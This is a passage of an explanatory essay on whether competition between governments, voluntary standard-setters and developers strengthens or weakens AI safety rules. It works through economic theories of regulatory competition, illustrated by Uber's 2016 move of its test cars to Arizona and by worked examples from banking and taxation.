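# Does competition between jurisdictions or developers discipline AI safety regimes?

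## Choosing among safety regimes

An AI safety regime is the set of rules, checks and penalties under which a company builds and releases an AI system. It may specify which tests a developer must run before releasing a model, what the developer must publish about the results, and how soon it must report an accident. Governments, private bodies and developers themselves all write such regimes. Where several coexist, a firm or person can sometimes leave one for another. Economists and lawyers call the resulting rivalry regulatory competition. The idea goes back to the economist Charles Tiebout, who in 1956 described towns competing for residents. Scholars still disagree about whether such rivalry improves rules or weakens them.

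Both positions have defenders in AI policy. Howell (2024), in *Competition in AI Regulation*, argues that quick convergence on one global rulebook would be the worst outcome, because nobody yet knows where the industry is heading and a bad rule without rivals could last a long time. Tshilidzi Marwala takes the other side in *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, March 2026). He writes that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome might move the work somewhere laxer, and that avoiding safety rules could then become a competitive advantage.

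These outcomes are usually called a "race to the top" and a "race to the bottom". In a race to the bottom, those who offer safety regimes lower their standards in turn to win or keep users, until all have weaker standards than they would have chosen together. In a race to the top, they raise standards in turn because users reward stricter ones. Both terms depend on agreement about which standards are better. Smuha (2021), in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, points out that people often disagree about this. A country that places little value on individual privacy, for example, will not regard weak privacy rules as a decline.

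### Who writes the rules

A provider is anyone who offers a safety regime. The most familiar providers are governments, which can pass binding laws such as the European Union's AI Act. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah state legislator Doug Fiefia has proposed a law requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. Governments also issue voluntary guidelines. Howell notes that those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology don't bind private firms and compete with voluntary guidelines from groups such as the Frontier Model Forum and the AI Alliance. A developer can adopt one set or several.

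Developers also provide safety regimes. A developer's safety framework is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and what it does when it finds them. The company writes the framework itself and can change it. Still, Marwala observes in the United Nations University article that a safety protocol at one major laboratory may influence global development sooner than a treaty that takes years to negotiate.

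In a hybrid regime, a government licenses private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to check whether developers comply with the rules. If the government licenses several, a developer can pick its own inspector, much as a company picks its auditor.

A developer therefore uses the safety regime of the state where it works and also provides its own to its customers and staff. It can face opposing pressures, with governments competing to offer it lighter rules while its customers ask for stricter ones.

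### Exit and voice

The economist Albert O. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gave the standard account of what people do when an organization lets them down. His later *Exit, Voice, and the State* restated the idea that discontented members or customers can either take their business elsewhere, which he called exit, or stay and complain in the hope of improving matters, which he called voice. For safety regimes, exit means leaving one provider for another or credibly threatening to, and voice means trying to change a provider from within by voting, lobbying, suing or protesting.

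| User | What the user can leave | Exit | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A state, a voluntary standard, an inspector | Moves its work, adopts another standard, hires another inspector | Lobbies, sues |
| Customer | A developer | Buys another company's model | Complains, bargains over contract terms |
| Employee | A developer | Resigns | Objects internally, reports problems to the authorities |
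| Investor | A developer | Sells, or declines to invest | Presses the board, votes shares |
| Resident | A state or country | Moves away | Votes, protests, sues |

When a developer closes a test site because of a rule, the state learns that it has lost a firm, but not whether the rule was useless or merely expensive. Voicing objections is slower than leaving and less clear as a signal, but it gives the state reasons. A threat to leave can work as well as leaving if the developer really could go and the state would want to keep it.

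Exit can also weaken voice. In Hirschman's example, the parents who care most about quality move their children from a declining state school to private schools, and those parents could have told the school exactly where it was failing. The school loses pupils but has no financial reason to improve, and it now hears less criticism. Something similar might happen at an AI developer whose most safety-minded employees resign. This doesn't always happen, though, and Hirschman later revised his view after the events of 1989 in East Germany, where the stream of people leaving led those who wanted to stay to protest in the streets.

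The bottom row of the table matters most for safety. Few people will move because of a state's AI rules, so residents depend almost wholly on voice, which they do use. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters in the US midterm elections said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Because the question combined AI and data centers, it is hard to know how many of those voters were thinking about safety and how many about construction nearby.

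### Four meanings of "discipline"

In general, discipline is pressure that makes a provider serve its users better. That leaves open which users, and better at what. People who say that competition disciplines a safety regime may mean any of the following:

- Less waste: the regime delivers the same safety with fewer forms, shorter delays or lower fees.
- A better match to what users want: a hospital can find a regime with slow, heavily tested releases, and a games studio can find a quicker one.
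- More safety for those who bear the risk, including people who never chose the regime and may never have heard of it.
- Lower cost for the regulated firm.

A firm's move to a cheaper regime does not prove that the regime it left was wasteful. The firm saves money by dropping a useful test as well as by dropping a pointless form, and the two savings look the same in its accounts.

Howell hopes for several of these gains at once, writing that competition helps to find what works "best for the firms, for consumers and for society". Her main evidence is broadband, where she finds that strict European network rules reduced and delayed investment compared with the lighter American ones. Investment is a poor measure of a rule meant to protect third parties from harm, though it may well be a fair test of broadband policy.

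Uber's test cars show how the meanings can differ. In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the special permit that 20 other companies had obtained. It said it did not need one because its cars could not yet drive themselves continuously. Voice of America's *Uber Moves Self-Driving Cars From California to Arizona* (2016) reports that California announced it would revoke the registrations of all 16 cars and invited Uber to apply for the permit. Uber declined and shipped its cars to Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, had been courting the company on social media and said his state wanted Uber even if California did not.

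The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that Arizona's only requirement for the automated driving itself was that someone inside or outside the car should direct its movement if necessary. Developers did not have to apply to test. Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no safety department. Its software also switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking, because both companies thought the two systems were incompatible.

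On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking system, assuming ideal sensors, and the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

The death can't be attributed entirely to Arizona's rules. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator looking at her phone while behind the wheel, and that Uber's weak safety culture contributed. It also listed the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. It is unknown whether California's permit would have prevented the death, but the case does show that Uber got a less burdensome regime with fewer checks to protect people crossing the road.

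### How competition reaches a provider

Uber's move is an example of relocation, the route most people have in mind when they talk about regulatory competition. A firm moves its staff, testing or legal seat to another jurisdiction, and the first jurisdiction loses jobs and tax revenue.

Competition can also work when nobody moves. Voters may see that a neighboring state handles the same problem better and vote against their own government. Economists call this yardstick competition, and Besley and Case (1995) studied it for taxes in *Incumbent Behavior*. It depends on voice, and voters must be able to see the difference, which is easier with a tax bill than with the risk of a rare accident.

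Where private bodies do the checking, a developer can change inspectors without relocating. This is the easiest form of exit, and it directly deprives the inspector of fees. Customers can also switch to a rival developer whose safety policy they trust more. Smuha cites a Capgemini Research Institute study indicating that consumers are more loyal to companies that ensure ethical AI and more willing to spend money with them. Critics of the European approach doubt that consumers would act on this preference if they had to pay for it.

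A market-access rule applies to any firm that sells or deploys a product in a jurisdiction, so a firm cannot escape it just by moving its offices. In Smuha's example, country A sets requirements for AI systems on its market. A firm in country B has to meet them to serve A's customers, just as A's own firms do. A firm that moves its head office from A to B therefore escapes the requirements only if it also gives up those customers. Some firms do keep products out of a market. In 2024 Howell reported that Meta would not launch its AI assistant in Europe because of European data protection law, and that Apple had responded similarly.

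In the second step of Smuha's argument, standards rise. Firms in B that export to A now face a cost that their purely domestic rivals don't, so they lobby B's government to adopt A's rules and make everyone at home pay the same. This works only if A's market is large and open to foreign trade.

How strongly a market-access rule binds a firm depends on what the firm would lose by staying out of the market. California required a permit from anyone testing self-driving cars on its roads, and Uber avoided the requirement by moving its cars to Arizona, where test driving was a good substitute for driving in San Francisco. A firm that gave up the customers of a whole continent could not replace them. A rule that applies on sale also does not cover a model that a developer uses only inside its own company in another country.

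### Floors, ceilings and preemption

Governments can limit how far the regimes beneath them diverge by setting a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum standard that regimes may exceed, so providers can still compete, but only by offering regimes at least that strict. A ceiling is a maximum standard, which stops providers from competing by being stricter than it allows.

In 2018, federal standards covered every new car sold in the United States, but the NTSB found that the federal road safety agency had set no required standard for automated driving systems. The agency had issued guidance and invited developers to submit a voluntary safety self-assessment. Uber submitted one in November 2018, more than seven months after the death in Tempe.

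Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces the laws of lower governments. A national law sets a ceiling if it forbids states to add their own obligations. Floor preemption displaces only weaker state laws and leaves more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, proposed floor preemption in November 2026 in place of a broader bar on new state obligations.

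### Three questions for the evidence

The claim that competition disciplines AI safety regimes bundles together three questions of fact:

1. Do users move, or credibly threaten to, in response to safety rules?
2. Do providers change the rules in response?
3. Does the change help those who bear the risk?

The first two questions adapt the conditions that *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) sets for any regulatory race. The third is the one that matters to the woman in Tempe, and answering yes to the first two does not answer it.

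Smuha doubts that firms can easily move between jurisdictions. Robot makers have factories to relocate, and AI services need enormous energy infrastructure to store and process data. Company law can make it awkward to change a firm's legal home, and tighter immigration rules can keep its workers from following. Firms without a team of specialised lawyers may not know which regime would suit them better. Uber's move was easier because it involved only a small fleet of cars and a neighbouring state. Firms also move for tax, talent and cheap power, so a study has to separate these motives from safety rules before treating a departure as evidence that firms choose among safety regimes.

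Governments may be too slow to respond. An EU law needs the cooperation of 27 member states, though an executive order can take much less time. Ducey signed Arizona's order in August 2015, sixteen months before Uber left California, so he cannot have been reacting to that departure. When Uber left, he was advertising a rule he already had. He suspended Uber's testing in March 2018 in response to a death, not to a company's exit.

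Smuha reasons that a country that neglects protection mostly hurts its own people, and so has a reason to do better, but she lists cases where this doesn't hold. The system may be purely for export, such as a tool for cyberattacks or for meddling in foreign elections. The government may not regard the effect as harm, or the damage may be hard to see or take years to appear. A spillover is harm or benefit that falls on people outside the regime that permitted it. Arizona's residents could at least vote against their governor, but people in another country who are hurt by a system their own government never approved have no vote there and no contract to cancel.

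## How the option to leave restrains governments in theory

The theory that exit improves government began with town services, where the people who can leave are the people the government serves. By the mid-1950s the economists Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson had concluded that no market could determine how much a government should spend on public goods. Samuelson defined a public good as one that each person can use without leaving less for anyone else. National defense is the usual example. To supply the right amount, a government has to know what the good is worth to each citizen, and citizens have reason to understate this in the hope that others will pay.

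In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, Tiebout (1956) argued that people can reveal what they want from local public spending, though not from national spending, by choosing where to live. A family leaving the city can pick a suburb with good schools, and a golfer can pick one with a municipal course, much as shoppers reveal their preferences by what they buy. Tiebout derived this result from seven assumptions, which AI safety regimes meet only in part.

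| Tiebout's assumption | AI safety regimes |
|---|---|
| People move freely to the town that suits them best | Partly met: changing inspectors is easy and moving a test fleet is fairly easy, but moving a data center is hard |
| They know how towns differ and act on it | Partly met: large developers have lawyers to compare regimes, while small firms and residents mostly don't |
| There are many towns to choose from | Partly met: US states can differ, but one AI Act covers the whole EU |
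| Jobs tie nobody down (everyone lives on dividends) | Broken: a developer needs its staff, and immigration rules may stop them from following |
| One town's services neither help nor harm another town | Broken wherever a system can hurt people outside the regime that permitted it |
| Each town has a cheapest size, set by something fixed such as a beach | Mostly broken: a rulebook can cover one more firm at little cost, though inspectors' time is limited |
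| Towns below that size recruit residents, and towns above it do the opposite | Half met: Arizona recruited Uber, but a state has little reason to send developers away |

Tiebout's model relies mainly on the assumptions that people can move freely, know what each town offers and have many towns to choose from. Anyone who dislikes the local mix of taxes and services leaves for a better one, until each town holds people who want roughly what it provides. The model's assumptions about town size explain why they don't all crowd into the same town. In Tiebout's example, a town is cheapest to run with 13,000 residents, who need 500 yards of beach. If the beach is 600 yards long, the town can't take twice as many people. Latecomers must settle for their second choice, so the match is only approximate unless a similar town exists elsewhere.

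Tiebout fixes each town's taxes and services at the start of his model and lets people choose where to live, so the governments don't respond to anyone. His result is therefore a better match between residents and services. He assumes but doesn't prove that towns keep their costs down, either because their managers are efficient or because other towns compete with them.

Later economists also modeled how governments respond. Wilson's *Theories of Tax Competition* (1999) describes a model in which landowners run each region and try to raise the value of their land by attracting residents. Since residents can get an equally good deal elsewhere, each region charges them exactly what it costs to serve them. The same reasoning applies to firms that pay for the public services they use.

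### From town services to safety rules

Lawyers and economists then extended the argument to regulation. Geradin and McCahery (2005), in *Regulatory Co-opetition*, explain that governments supply laws as firms supply products, and those that demand too much for what they provide lose residents and businesses. Supporters of this argument accept that it holds only if borders stay open and the rules do not cause significant spillovers. Even under those conditions, Geradin and McCahery doubt that competition can be presumed beneficial, and they favor a mixture of competition and cooperation. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn objects more broadly that governments mostly supply what markets supply badly, so competition among governments may bring back the same failures.

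Tiebout recognized that one town's policies can affect its neighbors. A town gains if its neighbor sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers if its neighbor neglects law enforcement. Where such spillovers are large, he thought some merging of functions might be justified, and he gave the state police and the FBI as examples. He also said his argument applied less strongly to states than to towns.

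Developers also differ from households in who benefits from what they pay for. A family that moves to a suburb pays the tax and uses the school. A developer that moves pays for a safety test, but much of the benefit goes to other people. Its choice of regime therefore shows what the developer wants, but little about what those people would pay for protection.

The assumption of full knowledge is easier to relax. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* points out that markets need only some customers to shop around, since the pressure they create benefits everyone else. Large developers could help small ones in this way, for example by getting a state to shorten a form they all have to fill in. Residents would benefit only if they wanted the same changes as the large developers.

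### Governments that want the money

Brennan and Buchanan, in *The Power to Tax* (1980), dropped the assumption that governments mean well. Their government, which they call Leviathan, tries to maximize its surplus, S = R − G, where R is its revenue and G is what it spends on public goods. If the constitution makes it spend a fixed share *a* of revenue on public goods, then S = (1 − *a*)R, so it maximizes its surplus by maximizing revenue.

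Suppose that people can leave at no cost and don't care where they live. Any government that keeps a surplus will lose its residents to one that doesn't. Even a greedy government then has to supply what people want at cost, so a constitutional limit on taxes is unnecessary. This is discipline in the sense of less waste, and it benefits taxpayers.

Brennan and Buchanan don't think real places are like this. People stay for a sunny beach or for the oil under the ground, and a government can charge them for staying. Brennan and Buchanan therefore expect citizens to still want some constitutional limits, with stricter ones for the national government, because leaving a country is harder than leaving a town.

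Brennan and Buchanan are also suspicious of harmonization. If states agree on a uniform tax, nobody can save tax by moving from one to another. They compare this to a cartel that the central government enforces by cutting grants to any state that taxes less than the rest. Supporters of regulatory competition make the same argument against central standards. On this view, a national AI rulebook would let regulators impose useless costs without losing any firms to a neighboring state.

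But Brennan and Buchanan also describe a case in which competition eliminates a useful public good. Suppose the good benefits the whole country and nobody can be excluded from it. If the states have to provide it, any state that raises a tax for it loses residents to states that don't, where they enjoy the good for free. In the end no state provides it. Brennan and Buchanan concede this loss, and say only that it may be smaller than the waste under a central government. Protection against an AI accident that crosses borders is a good of this kind. A check on test cars fits the description less well, because it mainly protects people in the city where the cars drive.

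### The rival's price plus the cost of moving

Moving costs limit how much competition can discipline a government. In a hypothetical example, a town charges each resident 120 a year for services that cost it 100 to provide. A rival town offers the same services for 105, and moving costs the equivalent of 10 a year. The first town can therefore charge up to 115, the rival's price plus the cost of moving, before residents would gain by leaving. Competition reduces its surplus per resident from 20 to 15.

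Moving costs a developer more once it has built something. Wilson describes a model by Eckhard Janeba in which a firm invests first and governments set their taxes afterwards. A single government would tax away all the profit, and the firm, anticipating this, would not invest. If the firm pays for spare capacity in two countries, its threat to leave either one is credible because it can shift production to the other, so the governments have to compete.

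To escape a market-access rule, a firm must give up its customers in that jurisdiction, which adds to the cost of leaving. A government with a large market can therefore demand more from developers, whether useful tests or pointless paperwork.

The result of the example changes if the services protect someone else. Suppose a safety regime costs a developer 120: 100 for tests that protect the public and 20 for wasteful paperwork. A rival regime requires the same paperwork but no tests, so it costs 20. If moving costs 10, the developer will leave if the first regime costs more than 30. Scrapping all the paperwork saves only 20, so to keep the developer the government must also cut the tests from 100 to 30, unless the developer's own customers value them.

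### When coordination does better

Competition between governments can reduce both waste and useful spending. In the standard model of tax competition, a state that taxes capital drives some of it into other states. Those states gain, but the taxing state considers only its own loss. All the states therefore tax less and provide fewer services than they would if they decided together.

In *Tax competition and Leviathan*, Edwards and Keen (1996) combine both effects in a model of governments that care partly about their residents and partly about spending that benefits only themselves. Whether coordination helps residents depends on how much capital flight distorts taxation and how much of an extra dollar the government would waste.

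For example, suppose that each state loses 20 cents of every extra dollar it tries to raise, because capital leaves. Collecting a full dollar then costs its residents $1.25, so the state stops raising taxes when another dollar of services is worth $1.25 to them. If all the states raise the tax together and capital has nowhere else to go, a dollar of revenue costs residents only a dollar. Residents gain if the governments waste 10 cents of that dollar, because the other 90 cents buys services worth about $1.13, but they lose if the governments waste 30 cents, because the remaining 70 cents buys services worth only about 88 cents. They break even when the governments waste 20 cents, the same share that a state loses to capital flight when it raises the tax alone.

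Governments gain less from coordinating if capital can leave the whole group. Parry, in *How Large Are the Welfare Costs of Tax Competition?*, notes that the distortion from tax competition shrinks as the supply of capital to the group becomes more elastic. By the same logic, an agreement among US states would achieve less if developers could easily go abroad.

Much of the disagreement about AI rules concerns these two quantities. Someone has reason to prefer competition if they believe that most compliance work is useless and that regulators will add more when they can, and reason to prefer coordination if they believe that the tests work and that developers can easily avoid them.

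Having two levels of government complicates how the option to leave restrains them. *Leviathan and Tax Competition in Federations* (Keen and Kotsogiannis, 2000) models state and federal governments that tax the same capital, each ignoring the revenue the other loses as a result. Taxes end up too high even though the states compete. A developer that owes similar reports to a state and a national regulator might be overburdened in the same way, and leaving the state would free it only from the state's requirements.

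### Competing over environmental standards

Pollution rules are closer to safety rules than taxes are. Oates and Schwab, in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988), modeled local governments that want to attract capital because it raises wages. Each chooses a tax or subsidy on capital and a local environmental standard. If the residents are all workers and decide by majority vote, competition leads to the best outcome for society. The jurisdictions don't tax capital, and they tighten the standard until a little more clean air is worth exactly what it costs.

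This works because the same people get the wages and breathe the air. If a town relaxed its standard further, its voters would lose more in air quality than they gained in wages, so they would refuse. The towns therefore compete for factories without starting a race to the bottom.

The result no longer holds if the town taxes capital. Each new factory then brings in tax revenue as well as higher wages, so the town has a reason to accept more pollution than its residents would otherwise tolerate. This is more likely if officials want the revenue for themselves. Brennan and Buchanan favored competition because they assumed governments were self-interested in this way, but here that self-interest makes competition worse for the environment.

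The result also fails if residents have different interests. Retired people breathe the air but earn no wages, so a majority of workers could choose a standard that is too weak for the town as a whole, and a majority of retired people could choose one that is too strict. The interests of AI developers' staff and the people exposed to their systems may differ in the same way.

Wilson, reviewing later models of such races, concludes that a race to the bottom depends on which taxes and subsidies governments can use. A state that can pay a developer to come has less need to offer it weaker safety rules.

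### Comparison without moving

Residents who can't afford to leave an expensive town can still vote out the mayor, but they don't know what the town's services ought to cost. The mayor may blame rising wages, perhaps rightly. But that excuse looks weak if a similar town nearby pays the same wages and charges 105. Yardstick competition thus helps voters tell bad luck from bad government, and it gives politicians who expect the comparison a reason to behave better.

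Tiebout anticipated the idea in a footnote. He wrote that a city manager whose taxes are high compared with those of similar communities will lose his job, and that the comparison is easy because other towns' costs are public. Moving costs don't weaken this pressure, so it could push the charge in the example from 115 down to the neighbor's 105, leaving the town a surplus of 5. But the pressure requires towns in similar circumstances and officials who want to be re-elected, and it fails if all the towns are equally wasteful.

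Serious AI accidents may be too rare for voters to use them to compare regimes. If a lax regime had a 1 percent chance of a serious accident each year and a strict one had half that, the lax regime would still have about a 95 percent chance of no serious accidents over five years, against nearly 98 percent for the strict one. Voters would probably see no serious accidents under either regime and higher costs under the strict one. Published reports of smaller incidents, which the Utah bill would require, would give voters more evidence for the comparison.

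### Rival rules as experiments

The discovery argument for competition is that nobody yet knows which AI rules work best, and trying different ones is a way to find out. Howell thinks it is too early to settle on one AI rulebook and compares testing rival rules to product development, in which successful features spread and unsuccessful ones disappear. On this view, legislators can write one set of AI rules into law once it has clearly outperformed the others.

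Geradin and McCahery say local experiments have a related advantage, because a bad rule does limited damage if it applies in only one place. They also point out that many benefits of decentralization don't depend on competition. States can learn from each other's mistakes even if no firm ever moves.

The lessons of such an experiment depend on who picks the winning rules. If developers pick them by moving, the rules that suit developers will win. If governments compare accidents, near misses and test results, they may learn which rules protect people, but they need comparable records and enough time, and this may take decades if accidents are rare. Howell worries about the opposite distortion, where a powerful regulator such as the EU spreads inferior rules because its market is so large.

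The harm from an experiment also has to stay mostly within the state that runs it. Arizona's permissive rules for test cars mainly endangered people on Arizona's roads, and other states could watch what happened. If a state tried lax rules on an AI model that later caused harm across the country, states with stricter rules would suffer too.

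## Why competition over safety rules can fail in theory

Harm that crosses borders is one reason to expect competition between safety regimes to fail. Hans-Werner Sinn's objection is broader because it also covers rules that protect a firm's own customers. In *The Selection Principle and Market Failure in Systems Competition* (1997), he argued that governments take on tasks where private markets have failed, which he called the selection principle. When governments compete for mobile firms and people, they expose those same tasks to market competition again, and he expected it to fail for the same reason.

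Sinn (2002) uses the welfare state as one example in *The New Systems Competition*. Most people would like insurance against a lifetime of low earnings, but nobody can sign such a contract before adulthood, and by then those who expect to do well won't join. A government solves this by making everyone contribute. But if people can move freely, high earners leave for countries with lower taxes and low earners arrive, so the public scheme fails much as a private one would have.

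The selection principle depends on the premise that governments step in only where markets fail. In *The Selection Principle and Market Failure in Systems Competition*, Sinn (1996) makes this an explicit condition of his argument that competition between governments can't work. Brennan and Buchanan's revenue-hungry government does much more than correct market failures, and so do some safety regimes. A test that protects the public fits the principle, because developers left to themselves would probably test too little. A pointless form corrects no market failure, so Sinn's argument gives no reason why competition shouldn't get rid of it.

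Sinn accepts that competition pushes wasteful governments to copy efficient ones, but he argues that they become efficient at serving their own country, which may not help the world as a whole. He compares governments to companies. Managers who love nature can keep their factory clean if they have no rivals, but under competition, cheaper polluters drive them out. He also doubts that models in which competition works well, such as Oates and Schwab's, include the essential features of rivalry between states.

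### When buyers can't judge quality

The part of Sinn's argument closest to safety rules concerns product quality. It applies where states accept one another's standards, so that a product made under one state's rules can be sold in all of them. In the European Union this arrangement goes by the name of mutual recognition. Kerber and Van den Bergh note that it wins almost universal praise for removing trade barriers and allowing regulatory competition, though they think it leads to serious inconsistencies. The argument runs as follows:

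1. Buyers can't tell a careful product from a careless one, so they pay the same for both.
2. Careful producers have higher costs and earn nothing extra for them, so they cut quality. Economists call this the lemon problem, after the slang for a bad used car.
3. A government fixes the problem at home by setting a minimum standard.
4. The borders open, and products arrive from many states with different standards. Buyers who couldn't judge the products can't judge the foreign rulebooks either.
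5. A state that loosens its standard now saves its producers money, while the price they get hardly changes. Many of the buyers who receive worse products live elsewhere.
6. Other states do the same, and standards fall below what buyers would have been willing to pay for.

Sinn calls the result a "competition of laxity". A hospital that buys an AI system for reading scans might face this problem because it can't easily test how often the system makes dangerous mistakes, and it may know even less about the tests the developer's home state required.

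### A worked case from banking

Sinn (2003), in *Risktaking, Limited Liability, and the Competition of Bank Regulators*, built a full model of the argument as it applies to banks. The buyers are savers who buy a bank's bonds, and a bond is of good quality if the bank is likely to repay it. Savers can't see how risky the bank's lending is.

These numbers are invented but follow the structure of his model. A bank borrows 100 from savers, promises to repay 110, and keeps 10 of its own money in reserve. It can lend the 100 to a careful business or a risky one. If the business fails, it repays nothing and the savers get only the bank's reserve.

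| | Careful loan | Risky loan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the business succeeds | 90% | 70% |
| Repayment to the bank if it succeeds | 120 | 150 |
| Average repayment to the bank | 108 | 105 |
| Bank's average profit | 8 | 25 |
| Savers' average receipts | 100 | 80 |

The bank earns 17 more from the risky loan while the savers lose 20, so the bank prefers it even though it is worse by 3 overall. As Sinn explains, the bank can lose only its reserve of 10, however badly the loan turns out.

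A government can solve the problem by requiring a larger reserve. If the bank has to hold 100, savers know they will get their money back, so they will lend for a repayment of 100. The bank then earns 8 on average from the careful loan and 5 from the risky one, so it chooses the careful one.

Now suppose half the savers live abroad and all the bank's owners live at home. If the government lets the bank go back to a reserve of 10 and the savers don't notice, they still lend for a repayment of 100. The bank switches to the risky loan. On average, it then earns 32 instead of 8, and the savers receive 73 instead of 100. The owners gain 24 and the savers at home lose 13.5, so the country is 10.5 better off. The foreign savers lose the other 13.5, so the world as a whole is 3 worse off.

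Sinn writes the government's aim as W = αL + βP, where L is the savers' expected gain, P is the banks' expected profit, and α and β are the shares of savers and bank owners who live in the country. If α is at least as large as β, the government protects savers fully. If β is larger, it protects savers too little, and if all the savers are foreign and all the owners are local, it doesn't protect savers at all. Sinn thought β was usually larger. In Germany, for example, foreigners owned about 3 percent of the equity in financial institutions but held 17 percent of the banks' bonds and other liabilities.

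An AI developer might put its home country in the same position. If most of the developer's owners live there and most of its customers live abroad, the country gets much of the profit from weak safety rules but little of the harm to customers.

### Whether buyers can judge the rules instead

Sinn's conclusion changes if savers can compare countries' banking laws, even if they can't see what loans a bank makes. In the example, they would expect banks in the lax country to make risky loans and would demand a repayment of about 139 to break even. Those banks would earn 5 instead of 8, and their government would want the strict rule back. Sinn proves this result but doesn't think it describes real savers. He points out that there are about as many banking laws as countries, and that few savers know what protects their money in Madagascar or Turkmenistan.

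Ernst Baltensperger, one of two economists who disagreed with Sinn in the same issue of the journal, answered that governments can't hide their laws and rarely change them without warning, and that rating agencies and the financial press can explain them to savers. Switzerland's capital rules for banks were among the toughest in the world, though by Sinn's logic they should have been light. Baltensperger thought a reputation for strictness was worth the cost.

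Spencer (2003), in *Can National Banking Systems Compete?*, noted that the market for dollar deposits held outside the United States was centered in London, where banks lightly regulated themselves, rather than in Grand Cayman, which had practically no regulation. This suggests that large depositors want some regulation and can recognize it, although London also attracted banks for other reasons.

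Spencer also expected banks to police one another. If savers can't tell good banks from bad, they demand higher interest from all of them, so the good banks have reason to expel the bad. Unregulated banks seem to have done this by deciding who could join the clearing house, where banks settle payments. Sinn replied that by the same reasoning, food companies would ban their reckless competitors and nobody would need food inspectors. Policing costs money, and each bank would rather another bank paid for it. AI developers would face the same problem, and they would also need to control something their careless rivals couldn't do without.

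Sinn conceded that London and Switzerland had reputations for sound regulation that worked something like brand names. But he didn't think investors could tell Thailand's rules from Malaysia's. His European example was the Pfandbrief, a German bond that is very safe because the law requires first-rate property as security, valued at about 40 percent below market prices. According to Sinn, issuers in other countries sold riskier imitations without having to pay investors more, and German regulators then came under pressure to relax their own rules. Neither side measured how well investors could distinguish between regimes, and Spencer concluded that the question was still unsettled.

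Apolte (2002), in *Jurisdictional competition for quality standards*, relaxed the assumptions of Sinn's model of product quality one at a time. Sinn assumed many small states. With a few large states, standards end up above the minimum but still below the best level. A plausible reason is that more of a large state's customers live at home, so its own lax standards harm it more.

*Jurisdictional Competition For Quality Standards* also finds that if governments can't use subsidies to compensate producers for the cost of strict standards, all the states generally converge on the standard of the state that cares least about quality, but go no lower. According to the paper, competition may do better than a single common standard when consumers can judge a government's standards better than they can judge the products.

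Buyers of AI systems have some advantages over Sinn's savers. Only a few jurisdictions have major AI developers, and a large company can pay lawyers to read the rules. But buyers have more trouble finding out how strictly a regulator enforces those rules, and Sinn considered this difficulty a large part of the problem for banks as well.

### Harm to people who aren't customers

Savers have a contract with their bank, so they can protect themselves if they learn enough about the bank. In a footnote, Sinn sets aside the case where victims have no contract with the firm and are too numerous to bargain with it. Many people whom an AI accident might hurt are in this position. They may know that a foreign regime is lax and still have no way to make the developer pay for the risk.

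Suppose a developer in one of ten states is subject to a safety rule. The rule costs the developer 40 and prevents 80 in harm, spread evenly across the ten states. Hosting the developer is worth 10 to a state, and moving would cost the developer 25, with all amounts covering the same period. The rule is worth having because it prevents twice as much harm as it costs.

A second state now offers to host the developer without the rule. The developer accepts, because it saves 40 and pays 25 to move. The second state gains 10 from hosting and suffers 8 of the harm, for a net gain of 2. The other nine states together suffer harm of 72, and the first state has also lost the developer.

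Two conditions have to hold for this to happen:

- The developer gains by moving: *c* > *m*, where *c* is the cost it saves and *m* is the cost of moving.
- The new host gains by being lax: *h* > *sH*, where *h* is the value of hosting, *H* is the total harm and *s* is the host's share of it.

If there were only two states, each would suffer harm of 40. The second state would lose 30 overall by being lax, so it wouldn't make the offer. If all the harm fell on the host, it would lose 70. If the harm is spread evenly, a state gains from being lax only if there are at least nine states, which fits Apolte's finding that a few large jurisdictions set better standards than many small ones.

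The first state can also keep the developer by cutting the cost of its rule to just under the moving cost of 25. If protection shrinks in proportion, the rule still prevents harm of about 50. The second state then gains nothing and suffers a tenth of the additional harm, so it may decide not to compete if it expects this response. If it does compete, the result is a weaker rule rather than no rule, much as in Sinn's bank model when some savers live at home.

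The example assumes that the other states can't keep the harm out. A market-access rule would help if the harm came only from products sold in those states. It does little against a system used to attack computers across a border, because the attack reaches people whether or not their state let the system onto its market. A minimum standard binding all ten states would stop any of them from offering to drop the safety rule.

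### When accidents are rare or permanent

Governments that compare regimes can misjudge the risk of rare accidents, just as voters do. Suppose the harm of 80 represents a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that does 80,000 in harm, and the other amounts are also annual. After 20 years the lax state would very probably have gained 200 and suffered no harm, and its neighbors might relax their own rules as a result. If they all did, no strict state would be left for comparison.

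Sinn noticed the same difficulty with banks. Savers can't learn how risky a bank is from its past failures, because a bank that goes bankrupt usually goes bankrupt only once. Investors also had no series of earlier collapses from which to learn how to judge Asian banking systems before the 1997 crisis. Expert ratings didn't solve this problem, since the main agencies failed to warn investors in time about Enron and WorldCom.

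The threat of a lawsuit also deters a developer less when the damage would exceed its assets. If the developer in the example has assets of 5,000, it can pay at most that much of the 80,000 in damage, so its expected payment is at most 5 a year, far less than the 40 a year that the safety rule costs. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would expect to pay 80 a year and would choose to follow the rule even if no state required it.

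Irreversible harm makes it harder to discover good rules by experiment. After an ordinary failure, a state can return to the old rule and other states can avoid the mistake. But if a state lets a developer publish a dangerous model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies by changing the rule. Other states will have learned that the rule was bad, but the copies can harm them too.

### Evasion and influence

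Developers can do more than obey a rule or move away. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) treats AI rules as a game between governments, which compete with each other, and companies, which may try to shape the rules in their favor.

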